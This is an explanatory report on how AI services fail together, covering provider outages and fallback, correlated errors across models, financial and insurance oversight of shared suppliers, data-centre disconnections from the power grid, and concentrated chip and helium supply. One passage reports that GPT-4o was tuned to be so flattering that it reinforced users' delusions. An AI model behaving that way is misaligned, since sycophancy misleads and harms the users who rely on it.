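Complaints from users have risen much faster. ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* describes Ookla's analysis of problem reports from American users, which counted the days on which a service received more than ten times its median number of reports. Four major AI apps had a combined 6 such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51. User growth probably explains part of this increase. If a service has five times as many users, the same fault will produce about five times as many complaints, and more faults will cross a threshold that reflects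 its quieter months.

Incident counts can also overstate disruption. Pingoru's *OpenAI Outage History*, an independent tracker, lists 43 OpenAI incidents in October 2026, with incidents open for 226 of the month's 744 hours. Many such entries are minor. For example, a November incident that lasted more than two days was a delay in reporting customers' costs.

Researchers have begun to collect these records more systematically. *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025) covered eight services from OpenAI, Anthropic and the chatbot company Character.AI. Its dataset, *LLM Service Outages and Incident Reports* (2024), ends in August 2024, before most of the recent growth. The data comes from the companies' own status pages, so it can't include faults the companies never posted.

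### Switching to another provider

A customer can guard against an outage by setting up a second provider. Products such as LiteLLM and OpenRouter resend failed requests to another provider automatically. According to Notebookcheck, ChatGPT was down 0.37% of the time and Claude 0.60%. If their failures were independent, they would be down at the same time for about three minutes in 90 days.

A shared fault lasting an hour would raise that to more than 60 minutes, and one could occur in several places. OpenAI and Anthropic both rent computing power from the large cloud companies. A customer may buy several developers' models through one cloud service, such as Amazon Bedrock, and lose them all if the cloud's identity check fails. Even models on separate clouds can need the same outside data. Microsoft's outage of November 2026, for example, broke the tools that let both OpenAI's and Anthropic's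 models search customers' mail.

When one provider fails, the others may also lack the capacity to take on its traffic. Suppose provider A handles 40 of every 100 requests, while B and C handle 30 each and can handle at most 40 each. If A fails, B and C can take only 20 of its 40 requests. If all 40 are split evenly between them, each receives 50 requests, or 125% of its capacity, and may start failing to serve customers who never used A.

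Trout and colleagues say that most application developers keep a backup with a different provider, and they count this as protection against a large correlated loss. A backup protects a customer when few others are switching, but during a long outage at one of the biggest providers, widespread backups would increase the surge of requests to other providers. Those providers can protect themselves by limiting how many requests each customer may send, but the limits may be too low for customers who have just arrived. A customer could reserve capacity in advance, but it would then pay for accelerators that it hardly ever uses.

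Even a single customer can lock itself out of a backup provider by retrying too often. In *ContinuityBench*, Pandey and Singh (2026), whose company makes software for switching between providers, simulated a provider failure during 100 simultaneous conversations. Their program retried the second provider at fixed intervals, and the resulting retry storm exceeded that provider's strict request limit. The program stayed locked out until Pandey and Singh added longer, randomly varied waits.

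An application can move a conversation to another model fairly easily if it keeps its own copy. When Pandey and Singh's software forwarded the full history, the second model's replies reflected a fact from earlier in the conversation after 99.2% of 750 switches, according to an automated judge.

Other parts of an application are harder to move. Engineers often adjust instructions by trial and error until one model behaves as they want, and another model may follow the same instructions differently. If it returns a date in an unexpected format, the program that reads the reply may fail. Models also differ in how they call outside tools, such as a program that looks up a bank balance. If a customer has trained its own version of a model at one provider, the other provider doesn't have it. A bank that wants a usable backup therefore has to test it before an outage and again whenever either model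 changes.

Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, proposes sorting AI systems by what a company could do without them. Some are *substitutable*, because another model could take over in time. Others are *degradable*, because the service could continue in a simpler form. A bank's chatbot is degradable if a staffed call centre can handle the extra calls and its staff still have the necessary skills. The rest are *irreducible*. Shelby's example is a model that checks payments for suspicious activity at a bank that has scrapped its older rule-based software. The bank could have avoided this dependence by keeping that software and updating its rules.

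A company can also run an openly available model on its own machines. Notebookcheck recommends a small local model over a second subscription for when a provider is unreachable, though it acknowledges that the local model's answers are not as good. But the company then has more to maintain. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 705 failures reported by users of the DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen models. Crashes made up 61.1% of them. The most common cause, at 45.7%, was the surrounding environment, including incompatible software versions, and users' configuration mistakes caused another 25.4%. The underlying causes were the same for all three families of models, so switching between them wouldn't avoid these failures.

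These reports can't show whether a self-hosted model is down more often than a commercial one, because nobody knows how many users had no trouble. Even if it is down more often, most of its failures affect only one company. Self-hosting could therefore increase the number of outages while making a very large one less likely.

### When different models make the same mistake

Switching helps only if somebody notices that the model has failed. In 14.5% of the severe incidents that Chen and colleagues studied, the service replied as usual but the content was wrong or unsuitable, or a safety filter malfunctioned. In 2025, OpenAI made its GPT-4o model more agreeable and withdrew the change a week later because the model had become too flattering, sometimes reinforcing users' delusions. The replies still arrived on time, so an uptime figure would not have shown the problem.

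An error of this kind can affect many companies if they all use the same model. Researchers call this *algorithmic monoculture*, by analogy with a region that plants a single crop. In 2021, the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan analysed a mathematical model in which two employers choose from the same applicants. They showed that the employers can make worse hires overall if both use the same algorithm than if each relies on its own judgement, even when the algorithm is more accurate. When the employers judge separately, one may hire a strong applicant whom the other overlooks. But each employer may do better individually by using the algorithm, so neither has a reason to give it up.

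In 2022, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed a measure of the harm to individuals. It is the share of people whom every system fails, divided by the share expected if the systems failed independently. Suppose five employers each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, all five reject one good applicant in 100,000 (0.1⁵). If they use the same model in the same way, all five reject the same one in ten, which is 10,000 times as many. An audit of any one employer would find a 10% error rate in both cases.

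Using models from different developers reduces this risk less than it would if the models' errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On a question with four options, two models choosing at random among the wrong answers would agree a third of the time. The study found that models agree more often than by chance, especially when they share a developer or a basic design, or when they are more accurate. A company that uses one model to check another's work may therefore miss errors that both models make.

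In another test, 15 models answered questions about Colombian law. According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was correct on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone. If 15 models were each right 70% of the time but made independent mistakes, a majority vote would be right about 95% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the correct answer, but there was no way to tell from the vote which one. The study recommends using better individual models or giving them reliable source material instead of counting votes.

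Part of the agreement may come from the questions. A misleading question can fool many models, as it can many people, even if they don't share a particular flaw. Some tests also contain mistakes. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined a test of more than 12,000 questions and found 160 that all 37 models got wrong. At least 36 models chose the same answer on seven of these, but for six of the seven, the official answer was wrong or more than one answer was correct.

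A higher correlation between models' errors doesn't always mean more shared errors. If two older models are each wrong 20% of the time, independently, they are both wrong on 4% of questions. Two newer models that are each wrong 3% of the time can both be wrong on at most 3%, even if they always fail together. Relying on the same few models is still a serious concern for decisions such as hiring, where a rejected applicant depends on getting a different answer from another employer.

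### What a regulator can see that a bank cannot

A bank can list its own contracts with AI companies, but it may not know that the firm that screens its payments and the firm that reads its documents use the same model provider. It knows even less about which providers its competitors depend on. Ten banks might each name the same backup provider, and each plan would look sensible on its own but could fail if all ten needed that provider at once. Shelby argues that only someone with information from the whole sector can assess this dependence.

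British law allows the Treasury to designate *critical third parties*, suppliers whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The first four are subsidiaries of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. The Bank of England and two other financial regulators began overseeing them on 13 July 2026, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). The law firm Pinsent Masons explains in *Cloud provider designations 'bring UK critical third parties regime to life'* that the four must comply with six broad rules, similar to the principles that already apply to British financial firms. Another law firm, Morrison Foerster, notes in *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* that the cloud outage of October 2025 affected many financial firms.

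The European Union has a similar regime under its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. In November 2025, EU regulators designated 19 technology companies as critical to the financial sector. They include the European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM, Bloomberg, Orange, Tata Consultancy Services and the London Stock Exchange Group, according to National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered 'critical' tech providers to financial sector*. British and European regulators agreed in January 2026 to work together to supervise such companies, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026).

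Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was among the first four companies Britain designated as critical third parties, although Google and Microsoft both offer AI models through their clouds. The Treasury may add others. Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026) describes the designations as a rolling programme, and Shelby reports that commentators expected it to include major AI providers.

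Designation gives regulators more information and some authority over a supplier, but it doesn't create another cloud for a bank to use. The rules may also miss silent errors. For each important service, British financial firms must set an *impact tolerance*, the most disruption the service can suffer before the harm becomes intolerable. Shelby points out that a model that answers promptly but wrongly would never breach a limit set only in hours of downtime. He proposes adding a minimum accuracy standard, which firms would check with test questions whose answers they know. If a model fell below the standard, firms would switch to their fallback, as they would if the model had gone offline.

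### Why insurers limit their cover

Insurers face the same problem across all the companies they insure. They call it *accumulation risk*, the risk that one event will produce many claims at once. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a given year. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the claims are independent, it will pay more than $20 million in fewer than one year in 500. If they all depend on one provider's failure, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average cost is the same, but few insurers of that size could survive a $1 billion loss.

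Trout and colleagues report that insurers currently manage this risk in AI policies by excluding large outages at model providers and capping payouts at tens of millions of dollars. Both measures protect the insurer but leave customers with much of the loss. Some insurers may also be exposed without realising it, through older cyber and liability policies that don't mention AI.

Many of the report's contributors work in insurance and would benefit from a larger market for AI cover. The exclusions are weak evidence that a huge outage is likely, since insurers often avoid risks when they have too little data to set a price. Trout and colleagues want insurers to record which clouds and model providers their customers use. These records could reveal shared dependence in industries that the financial regulators don't supervise, but competing insurers would have to agree to pool their data.

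## How data centres and power grids can disrupt each other

Two AI companies that use different clouds and different software can still lose service together if their data centres share a power grid. Data centres can also disrupt the grid. In some places they now draw so much electricity that grid operators have trouble when many of them stop drawing it at the same time, and the equipment that protects the data centres can cause this within seconds.

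### Six voltage dips

Just after 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester, a device that protects equipment from voltage surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt transmission line and short-circuited it. Nearby data centres then stopped taking about 1,500 megawatts (MW) from the grid. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets standards for the continent's large power grids, reconstructed the event in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, dated 8 January 2025 and announced the next day (NERC, 2025). NERC doesn't name the place, but PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and other eastern states, records a loss of this size on that date in the area of the Virginia utility Dominion Energy.

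The line's circuit breakers cleared the first short circuit in 42 milliseconds. Many faults on power lines are temporary, such as a branch touching a wire, so breakers usually switch the line back on automatically in case the fault has gone. This fault was permanent, and each attempt caused another short circuit. The breakers at each end of the line tried three times, with both ends making the first attempt together. Including the original fault, this caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds. The dips lasted about a third of a second in total and cut the voltage in the area to between 25% and 40% of normal.

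A data centre rides out such dips with an *uninterruptible power supply* (UPS), which takes over the moment the grid voltage drops. NERC found three patterns of behaviour:

- A UPS with batteries usually hands the load back to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers.
- A diesel rotary UPS uses a spinning flywheel to supply power while a diesel engine starts. Staff usually have to switch the load back to the grid by hand.
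- Some data centres count the dips. If they detect a set number within a set time, typically three within a minute, they move to backup power and stay there until somebody reconnects them.

When the third dip came, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 MW dropped off the grid and stayed off for hours. Utility equipment did not disconnect any of it.

Each side's equipment worked as its designers intended, but nobody had coordinated the two. If the utility had limited its breakers to one reconnection attempt, the data centres would have counted only two dips, and most of the load would probably have stayed on the grid. NERC now advises utilities to consider data centres when they set up automatic reconnection. In POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services giving his own views, argues that operators made matters worse by copying designs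 from campus to campus. Their sites therefore had similar settings and disconnected together, a common-cause failure.

### Why losing demand raises the frequency

The generators in conventional power stations all spin in step, and their speed sets the grid's frequency, which is normally 60 hertz (Hz) in North America. If demand suddenly falls, the turbines keep driving the generators as hard as before. The surplus energy speeds them up, and the frequency rises.

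Heavier rotors speed up more slowly. Engineers describe this with the inertia constant H, the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the spinning rotors could supply the generators' full output. If the generators have a total capacity S and normally run at frequency f, a sudden loss of demand ΔP changes the frequency at an initial rate of

rate of change = ΔP × f / (2 × H × S)

The 2 is there because a spinning rotor's energy is proportional to the square of its speed, so a 1% increase in speed takes about 2% more energy.

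If an illustrative grid with 60 gigawatts (GW) of generators and an H of 4 seconds loses 1.5 GW of demand, the frequency starts to rise by 1.5 × 60 / (2 × 4 × 60), or about 0.19 Hz per second. A loss of 5 GW gives about 0.63 Hz per second, which would take the frequency to 60.5 Hz in 0.8 seconds if nothing responded. No operator could act in that time, so the grid relies on automatic controls that reduce the power going into the turbines. If the frequency gets too high, generators disconnect to avoid damage, and the grid may go from a surplus of power to a shortage.

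In July 2024, the frequency rose only to 60.047 Hz and returned to normal in about four minutes. Virginia belongs to the Eastern Interconnection, a synchronised grid that covers most of eastern North America and is far larger than the grid in the example. In a grid ten times the size, the same loss of load has a tenth of the effect on frequency. Texas has a separate and much smaller grid, so its size protects it less. Solar panels and batteries don't add spinning mass, and halving the inertia constant H would double the rate at which the frequency changes.

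The sudden loss of demand also raises the voltage because the lines are carrying less power. In 2024 it rose to 7% above normal, and operators had to disconnect equipment that was keeping it high. NERC judged that neither the frequency nor the voltage had reached a dangerous level. It was concerned that planners had always prepared for the sudden loss of a large power station but not of so much demand.

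### A second wave

A larger loss followed two years later, at 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, when a mechanical failure took another 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia out of service. Data centres immediately disconnected 2,970 MW, according to Dominion's preliminary findings, which PJM published. The voltage rose as a result, which made data centres disconnect another 1,099 MW.

Total demand on PJM's grid fell by 3,779 MW, from 99,984 MW to 96,205 MW. This was less than the two waves combined, perhaps because some of the load had returned between them. PJM (2026) later put the loss at nearly 3.9 GW, the largest of its kind in PJM's history. Operators cut generation and rebalanced the grid within nine minutes, compared with the 30 minutes allowed under NERC's standards.

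The first wave was another common-cause failure, because the data centres reacted to the same dip. The second was the start of a cascade. Each megawatt lost in the first wave led to the loss of about 0.37 MW more, which in the branching model is low enough for a cascade to die out. But the ratio may change as data centres grow. A bigger first wave would push the voltage higher and could exceed the voltage limits of equipment that stayed connected this time.

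Dominion's area had also lost about 1,500 MW in February 2025. According to Savalia, NERC's 2026 report on the state of the grid counted two losses above 1 GW at data centres in 2025 and many above 0.1 GW. The size of such a loss depends mainly on how many sites have sensitive settings and how close together they are, and little on whether a worn-out part, a storm or a deliberate attack caused the dip.

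### The pulse of a training job

A data centre can also disturb the grid while it stays connected. In synchronous training, GPUs draw close to full power while they calculate and less while they wait to exchange gradients. All the GPUs in a training job pause together, so their demand doesn't average out as it does across thousands of households that turn their kettles on at different times.

Suppose a cluster repeatedly draws 150 MW for 15 seconds while it calculates, then 90 MW for 5 seconds while it exchanges results. Its demand would drop by 60 MW and rise again three times a minute. Real jobs do some of the calculation and exchange at the same time, which changes the size and timing of the swings. A failed job can cause a bigger drop because all the GPUs may go idle at once, and jobs on the largest clusters fail every few hours.

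The timing of changes in a data centre's demand matters as well as their size. Generators in distant parts of a grid can oscillate slightly against one another, often over a few seconds, and demand that rises and falls at the same pace can strengthen the oscillation. Roberts (2026), in *Why is NERC so worried about data centers?*, describes such oscillations as one way data centres could contribute to a widespread blackout. He also discusses batteries and software updates that could enable data centres to support the grid.

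A battery can smooth the swings by discharging while the GPUs calculate and charging while they wait. The cluster in the example uses 135 MW on average, so the battery would supply 15 MW for 15 seconds and then take in 45 MW for 5 seconds. Each cycle would use only about 63 kilowatt-hours of storage, roughly the capacity of an electric car's battery. But a car's battery couldn't charge at 45 MW, or repeat the cycle 4,320 times a day for long. The cluster's battery therefore has to be built for power and durability more than for storage.

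Software can do the same job by giving the GPUs pointless calculations while they wait. This needs no new equipment, but keeping the example cluster at 150 MW would use 11% more electricity. Software can also make a job start and stop gradually. Software is less dependable in a crash, because the fault that stops the GPUs may stop the smoothing program too. Salpekar and colleagues mention that Meta's 100,000-GPU cluster already has a system for smoothing sudden changes in its power use.

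### NERC's alerts

In September 2025, NERC issued a Level 2 alert that recommended ways to connect large users safely and asked the companies that run the grid about their practices. NERC found that these companies generally lacked adequate procedures for data centres. It looked at 33,282 MW of operating data centres, and the companies' models couldn't predict how 77% of that load would behave in a disturbance, according to SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand*.

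The actual losses had also surprised planners, whose studies had not predicted them, as NERC (2026) noted in April. Three months earlier, NERC (2026) had published a review of cryptocurrency mines that similarly reduced their demand during ordinary line faults. On 4 May 2026, NERC moved to a Level 3 alert, its highest. According to its *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026), NERC had observed both sudden losses of demand and strong oscillations that developed within seconds, leaving operators little or no time to respond.

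The alert, NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), sets out seven actions for grid companies:

1. Collect detailed data on each site, including its UPS settings and how quickly its demand can change, and model its computers separately from its cooling.
2. Work out how much more computing load an area can take before it becomes unstable, and which faults could make many sites disconnect.
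3. Study a site again if it grows, changes its settings or takes on different work, such as AI training in place of cryptocurrency mining.
4. Test each site before it enters service, if possible by raising and lowering the voltage by 10% with the computers running.
5. Make sure that the grid's own equipment doesn't cut sites off during ordinary faults, and help their owners keep them connected.
6. Install recorders that capture how a site behaves during a disturbance.
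7. Set up direct communication with the sites and give them instructions that prevent emergencies.

NERC says companies must take these actions, but the alert carries no penalty for ignoring them. Companies only had to acknowledge the alert by 11 May and report on their progress by 3 August. It went to grid companies, not to data centres, which don't yet have to register with NERC. Draft rules would require sites of 20 MW or more to register if they connect at 60 kilovolts or above and have more than 1 MW of computing equipment.

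According to Henry and Quigley (2026), in *Texas RE Update*, NERC was still reviewing the August responses on 21 August. It planned to report on them in the autumn to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees it in the United States. The report will be anonymised, so it may show how many companies are unprepared but not which ones.

### When the generators start but the cooling stops

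Grid faults can also disrupt data centres. On 29 May 2026, a thunderstorm cut power to several Microsoft data centres in its West US 2 region in Washington state. The storm covered a wide enough area to affect all three of the region's availability zones.

Azure (2026) reported in its preliminary review that the backup generators took over successfully in every zone. But according to an earlier status message, preserved in Pingoru's *Azure incident*, some generators couldn't synchronise under the sudden load and others overheated. The later review is probably more reliable, though Microsoft was still investigating when it published it.

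The cooling failed instead. Some components developed faults and went into lockout, a protective state in which they stay off until restarted. Customers noticed problems ten minutes after the power cut, and sixteen minutes later safety systems began shutting down servers that were close to overheating. Staff had to reset chillers by hand, some several times. They had the temperature under control by 06:00 UTC, less than two hours after the lightning.

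The last services didn't recover until 02:30 the next morning. The servers mostly needed only a restart, but engineers had to check the storage systems one after another for damaged data. A cooling failure of under two hours led to a 22-hour outage.

The cooling faults appeared in all three zones within minutes of the power cut, so the storm presumably triggered them somehow, although Microsoft describes them as independent of the switch to generators. The zones had separate buildings and generators but the same weakness in their cooling. Microsoft is now considering whether the controls should keep cooling running at reduced capacity instead of shutting it off to protect the equipment.

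The outage also affected companies that rent space on Azure. The data company Snowflake warned customers that they might be unable to start new computing clusters for about two hours, though clusters already running might be unaffected (Snowflake, *Azure*, 2026). Google's and Amazon's control-plane failures followed a similar pattern.

### When the generators never start

On 20 October 2026, the generators were the problem at a London building that houses one of Google Cloud's three zones in the city. The building normally has two utility feeds, A and B, each able to carry the whole load. A generator test on 14 October had revealed problems on the B side, so engineers opened the breaker on feed B to make repairs and ran the building on feed A alone.

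At 06:53, an underground cable failed outside the building and cut feed A. The batteries were supposed to last about five minutes while a controller started the generators. But the controller's sensors measured voltage on the utility's side of the breakers. Feed B was still live up to its open breaker, so the controller detected a healthy supply and didn't start the generators, according to Google Cloud (2026).

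The backup controller ran the same program and used the same sensors as the first, so it made the same mistake. Staff tried to move the load remotely, but the live reading on feed B blocked that as well. The batteries ran out at 07:00. Staff switched to a standby utility supply, which was ready at 07:54, but most customers' machines didn't recover until 13:08.

The other two zones kept their power, but many of their customers also had problems. Work moving out of the failed zone used up their spare capacity, and some regional control software kept sending requests to unavailable components. A type of disk that stores copies in two zones sometimes failed to switch over, which held up databases whose owners had paid for protection against this kind of failure. Google says it designs regional services to survive the loss of a zone and that the effects outside the zone were unexpected.

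Google controlled the wiring and the program but not the cable. If the boundary is drawn at the building, an external trigger exposed a latent internal condition. That condition caused harm only after somebody opened a breaker while the feed behind it was live and feed A then failed. Google has since corrected the program and tested the generators under a full load. It also planned to check similar sites worldwide, and its London staff now practise the emergency procedure twice per shift.

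A much smaller disturbance had caused an outage at a data centre in the Netherlands three months earlier. Google Cloud (2026) traced the outage to a three-millisecond voltage drop that tripped the breakers on both utility feeds. One of the two backup units failed to take the load. A cooling controller also lost power briefly and did not send the water pumps a restart command, so the chillers shut down. The hall reached 44°C, and three specialised services were each down for part of the next 15 hours.

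In both Google cases, construction or repairs had taken the redundant equipment out of service. Feed B was disconnected in London, and building work had made the second cooling system in the Netherlands unavailable. A site designed with redundant equipment may therefore have no backup when a failure occurs. If each of two feeds is out for planned work five days a year, at different times, the site depends on a single feed for ten days a year, or about 3% of the time.

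### Whether data centres should stay connected

A *ride-through rule* requires a user or a power station to stay connected through voltage dips up to a certain depth and length. Such a rule would have reduced both large losses in Virginia, because the breakers cleared the faults normally and the voltage soon returned. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said of the 2026 event that the data centres are too sensitive and disconnect too early.

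A data centre can ride through a voltage dip without its computers losing power. A server's own power supply can typically bridge only around 20 milliseconds, and the dips of 2024 lasted 42 to 66, but a battery UPS can carry the servers through the dip and return them to the grid straight afterwards. Grid operators can cope much more easily with a load that disappears for a fraction of a second than with one that stays off the grid for hours. For many sites, then, the most useful change may be to stop counting dips or to allow more of them before disconnecting, as Savalia recommends.

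Savalia supports ride-through but acknowledges its drawbacks. It lets a disturbance travel further into the building than current designs allow, which could expose sensitive equipment. Some of the work only requires changing settings, but some requires new firmware from manufacturers or a redesign that takes years, and some existing equipment can't ride through disturbances at all. Operators would also have to share their protection settings and let the utility vary the voltage while their computers run. He explains that switching to batteries costs an individual operator nothing, while losing a rack of servers is very expensive.

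The outages at Google suggest that switching to backup power carries some risk, since a controller, generator or cooling pump can fail during each switch. Suppose 100 buildings switch at the same moment and each has an independent 1% chance of a serious problem. The chance that at least one has a serious problem is 63% (1 − 0.99^100). A building that stays on the grid avoids that risk, but the disturbance could damage its equipment. Knowing which risk is greater would require failure records from many sites.

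The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, objects that the rules could treat data centres differently from other users. Its vice president of energy, Aaron Tinjum, told SAN that NERC's guidance should reflect what data centre equipment can and can't do. That is reasonable, especially for older sites. The complaint about unequal treatment is weaker, because wind and solar farms also used to disconnect during minor dips. PJM adopted voluntary guidelines for them in 2019, and Savalia notes that such plants eventually came under mandatory standards.

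Planners can also put pressure on data centre operators without a rule. If a Texas data centre's settings are uncertain, the state's grid operator, ERCOT, advises planners to assume that the site will disconnect whenever the voltage stays below 75% of normal for 20 milliseconds, and stay disconnected for the rest of the simulation. All six dips in 2024 were deeper and longer than that. A data centre operator that can prove its equipment stays connected through worse dips gets a more favourable study, so it has a reason to test the equipment and share the results. Savalia wants utilities to publish the sequence in which their breakers reconnect, so that data centre operators can adjust to it.

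Texas's ride-through requirements took effect on 1 August 2026. For the rest of the country, FERC ordered NERC on 16 July to file at least one new or revised standard for computing loads by the end of the year (Meier, 2026, *NERC Computational Load Update*). In August, PJM expected NERC's first standards to leave out minimum ride-through requirements, which would follow in 2027. NERC and PJM sent FERC separate proposals in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). PJM's proposal is meant to keep data centres connected during disturbances.

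Data centres can also disrupt the grid when they reconnect. If 1,500 MW returns at once, the frequency falls as quickly as it rose when the load disconnected, so NERC wants utilities to agree with large users on how fast they may reconnect. David Souder, PJM's executive director of system operations, argues that such requirements need to be in place before a data centre connects. The sites that dropped nearly 4 GW in July 2026 are already connected, and some may need new equipment before they can comply.

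## How concentrated chip supply turns a local loss into a general shortage

Only a few factories in the world can make the chips that data centres need, so a fault at one of them, or at one of its suppliers, can leave buyers on several continents short for months. In 2026, a war in the Gulf cut off about a third of the world's supply of helium, a gas that chip factories can't work without.

### What goes into an accelerator

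Nvidia and other chip designers send their plans to a foundry, which prints the circuits onto discs of silicon called wafers. For the most advanced chips, the foundry uses *extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines*, which project very fine patterns with light. The processor also needs *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep it busy. *Advanced packaging* then joins the processor and the memory on a shared base. Every stage uses specialty materials, such as light-sensitive coatings and very pure gases.

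| Input | Main suppliers | Time to replace a lost supplier |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML of the Netherlands (100%) | More than ten years |
| Leading-edge fabrication | TSMC (72.5% of all foundry sales, and more of the most advanced chips), Samsung, Intel | Three to five years |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix (more than half in 2025), Samsung, Micron | One to three years |
| Advanced packaging | Mostly TSMC | One to two years |
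| Helium | United States (about 43%), Qatar (about 33%) | Weeks to months from an existing source, years from a new one |

The times are rough estimates based on past projects. TSMC announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. Experience with a related product doesn't remove the delay. Samsung, one of the world's largest memory makers, took about a year and a half to get one version of its HBM approved by Nvidia.

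### Output follows the scarcest input

Suppose an accelerator needs one processor, eight memory stacks and one place on a packaging line. The number of accelerators that the industry can finish in a month is

accelerators = min(processors, memory stacks ÷ 8, packaging places)

If the month's supply is 100,000 processors, 640,000 memory stacks and 90,000 packaging places, the industry can finish only 80,000 accelerators before it runs out of memory. A fire that destroyed a tenth of the processors would not reduce output, since 20,000 were already surplus. A fire that destroyed a tenth of the memory would cut output to 72,000 and leave 28,000 processors without memory. Making 25% more memory would raise output only to 90,000, because there are no more packaging places.

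Competing chip designers rely on the same few suppliers, so a buyer can't avoid a shortage of memory or packaging by switching brands. The shortage can also affect people who never buy an accelerator, because memory makers can use much of the same factory space for either HBM or ordinary memory. When they favour HBM, they make less memory for phones and laptops.

A helium shortage could also reduce the supply of processors and memory at the same time, because foundries and memory makers both need the gas.

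### What a map of contracts can miss

Cen and colleagues' map of the AI industry from November 2022 to October 2026 could, in principle, show which suppliers matter most. A language model read each document twice to identify relationships for the map. The researchers checked 50 of these relationships by hand, confirmed 45 in every detail, found one with the wrong status and couldn't check the sources of the other four.

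They then scored how far upstream each company sits by comparing how much it supplies to others with how much it receives. TSMC ranked furthest upstream. They also sorted the map into clusters of companies that deal mainly with one another and counted each company's partners in other clusters, reasoning that losing a well-connected company would do the most harm. In the hardware part of the map, Nvidia had 165 such partners, AMD had 48, and TSMC ranked eighth with 27. ASML wasn't in the top ten.

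This ranking is a poor guide to which supplier's loss would do the most damage. Nvidia can't deliver its chips without TSMC, and TSMC can't expand its most advanced production without ASML, but each dependency may count as only one link. A supplier with few customers can still be a single point of failure for the whole industry. Identifying such a supplier requires knowing what it provides and how long its customers could manage without it, which public announcements rarely include.

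The map is more useful for tracking change. The busiest tenth of companies has held a growing share of the relationships since late 2023. But the number of equal-sized companies that would give the same concentration score has also risen, which suggests that the network is becoming less concentrated by that measure.

### The attacks on Ras Laffan

Helium conducts heat well and doesn't react with other substances, so chipmakers use it to cool wafers and to carry reactive gases. They also use it to find leaks in vacuum chambers, because its atoms slip through tiny gaps. The president of Polar Semiconductor, a chipmaker in Minnesota, told CBS News that 40–50% of the company's machines use helium in some way (*Helium in short supply as Iran war continues, with spot prices tripling*).

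Most producers extract helium as a by-product of natural gas. Qatar produced about 63 million of the world's 190 million cubic metres of helium in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat*. Qatar produces its helium at Ras Laffan, an industrial city on the Gulf, and ships almost all of it through the Strait of Hormuz.

Tom's Hardware dates the strikes on Ras Laffan to 28 February 2026, with production stopping two days later. But S&P Global's *QatarEnergy suspends LNG production after military attacks* (2026) reports that Qatar's defence ministry announced an Iranian drone attack on 2 March and that the state company QatarEnergy stopped production the same day. Tom's Hardware probably confused the date of the strikes with the start of the war, during which drones also hit Amazon's data centres in the region. QatarEnergy declared *force majeure*, a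 notice that events beyond its control prevented it from meeting its contracts, on 4 March, according to Arab News' *QatarEnergy announces force majeure following Iran attacks* (2026). The lasting damage came from missiles on 18 March and early on 19 March, according to OEDigital's *Qatar LNG Exports Cut 17% After Missile Strikes, $20B Revenue Loss Expected* (2026).

The production halt and the missile damage had very different effects on supply. The missiles damaged two of the site's 14 gas-processing units, and QatarEnergy expected repairs to take three to five years, according to S&P Global's *QatarEnergy expects 3-5 years to repair LNG facilities after strikes* (2026). Qatar put the resulting cut in its helium exports at 14%. Since Qatar supplied a third of the world's helium, that is less than 5% of world supply. The rest of the loss came from the production halt and the closed strait,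 and much of it could end once ships can pass.

Phil Kornbluth, a helium consultant, said in October that the shortage would probably end "tomorrow" if the strait reopened, according to Marketplace's *Helium is back on the U.S. list of 'critical materials'* (2026). He was presumably exaggerating, since Qatar would have to restart its plants and the cargoes would then take weeks to arrive by sea. CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think* reports that the operator hadn't disclosed how badly the attacks damaged the helium equipment.

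### Why the chip factories kept running

East Asian chipmakers looked badly exposed. Taiwan bought nearly 88% of its rare gases, including helium, from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). It bought 69% of its helium from the Gulf states as a whole in 2024, according to IIR News Intelligence's *QatarEnergy Declares Force Majeure on Long-Term LNG Contracts*. South Korea bought 64.7% of its helium from Qatar in 2025. Japan was better placed, with about 60% of its helium coming from the United States and 37% from Qatar, according to TrendForce.

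Helium is hard to store for long. Suppliers ship it as a liquid at about −269°C, and as it warms it turns back into gas and escapes. Most containers hold it for 35 to 48 days before losing too much, Kornbluth said in Hindustan Times' *Iran War Chokes Off Helium Supply Critical for AI*. The Iran war trapped hundreds of these containers, which cost about $1 million each, in the Middle East.

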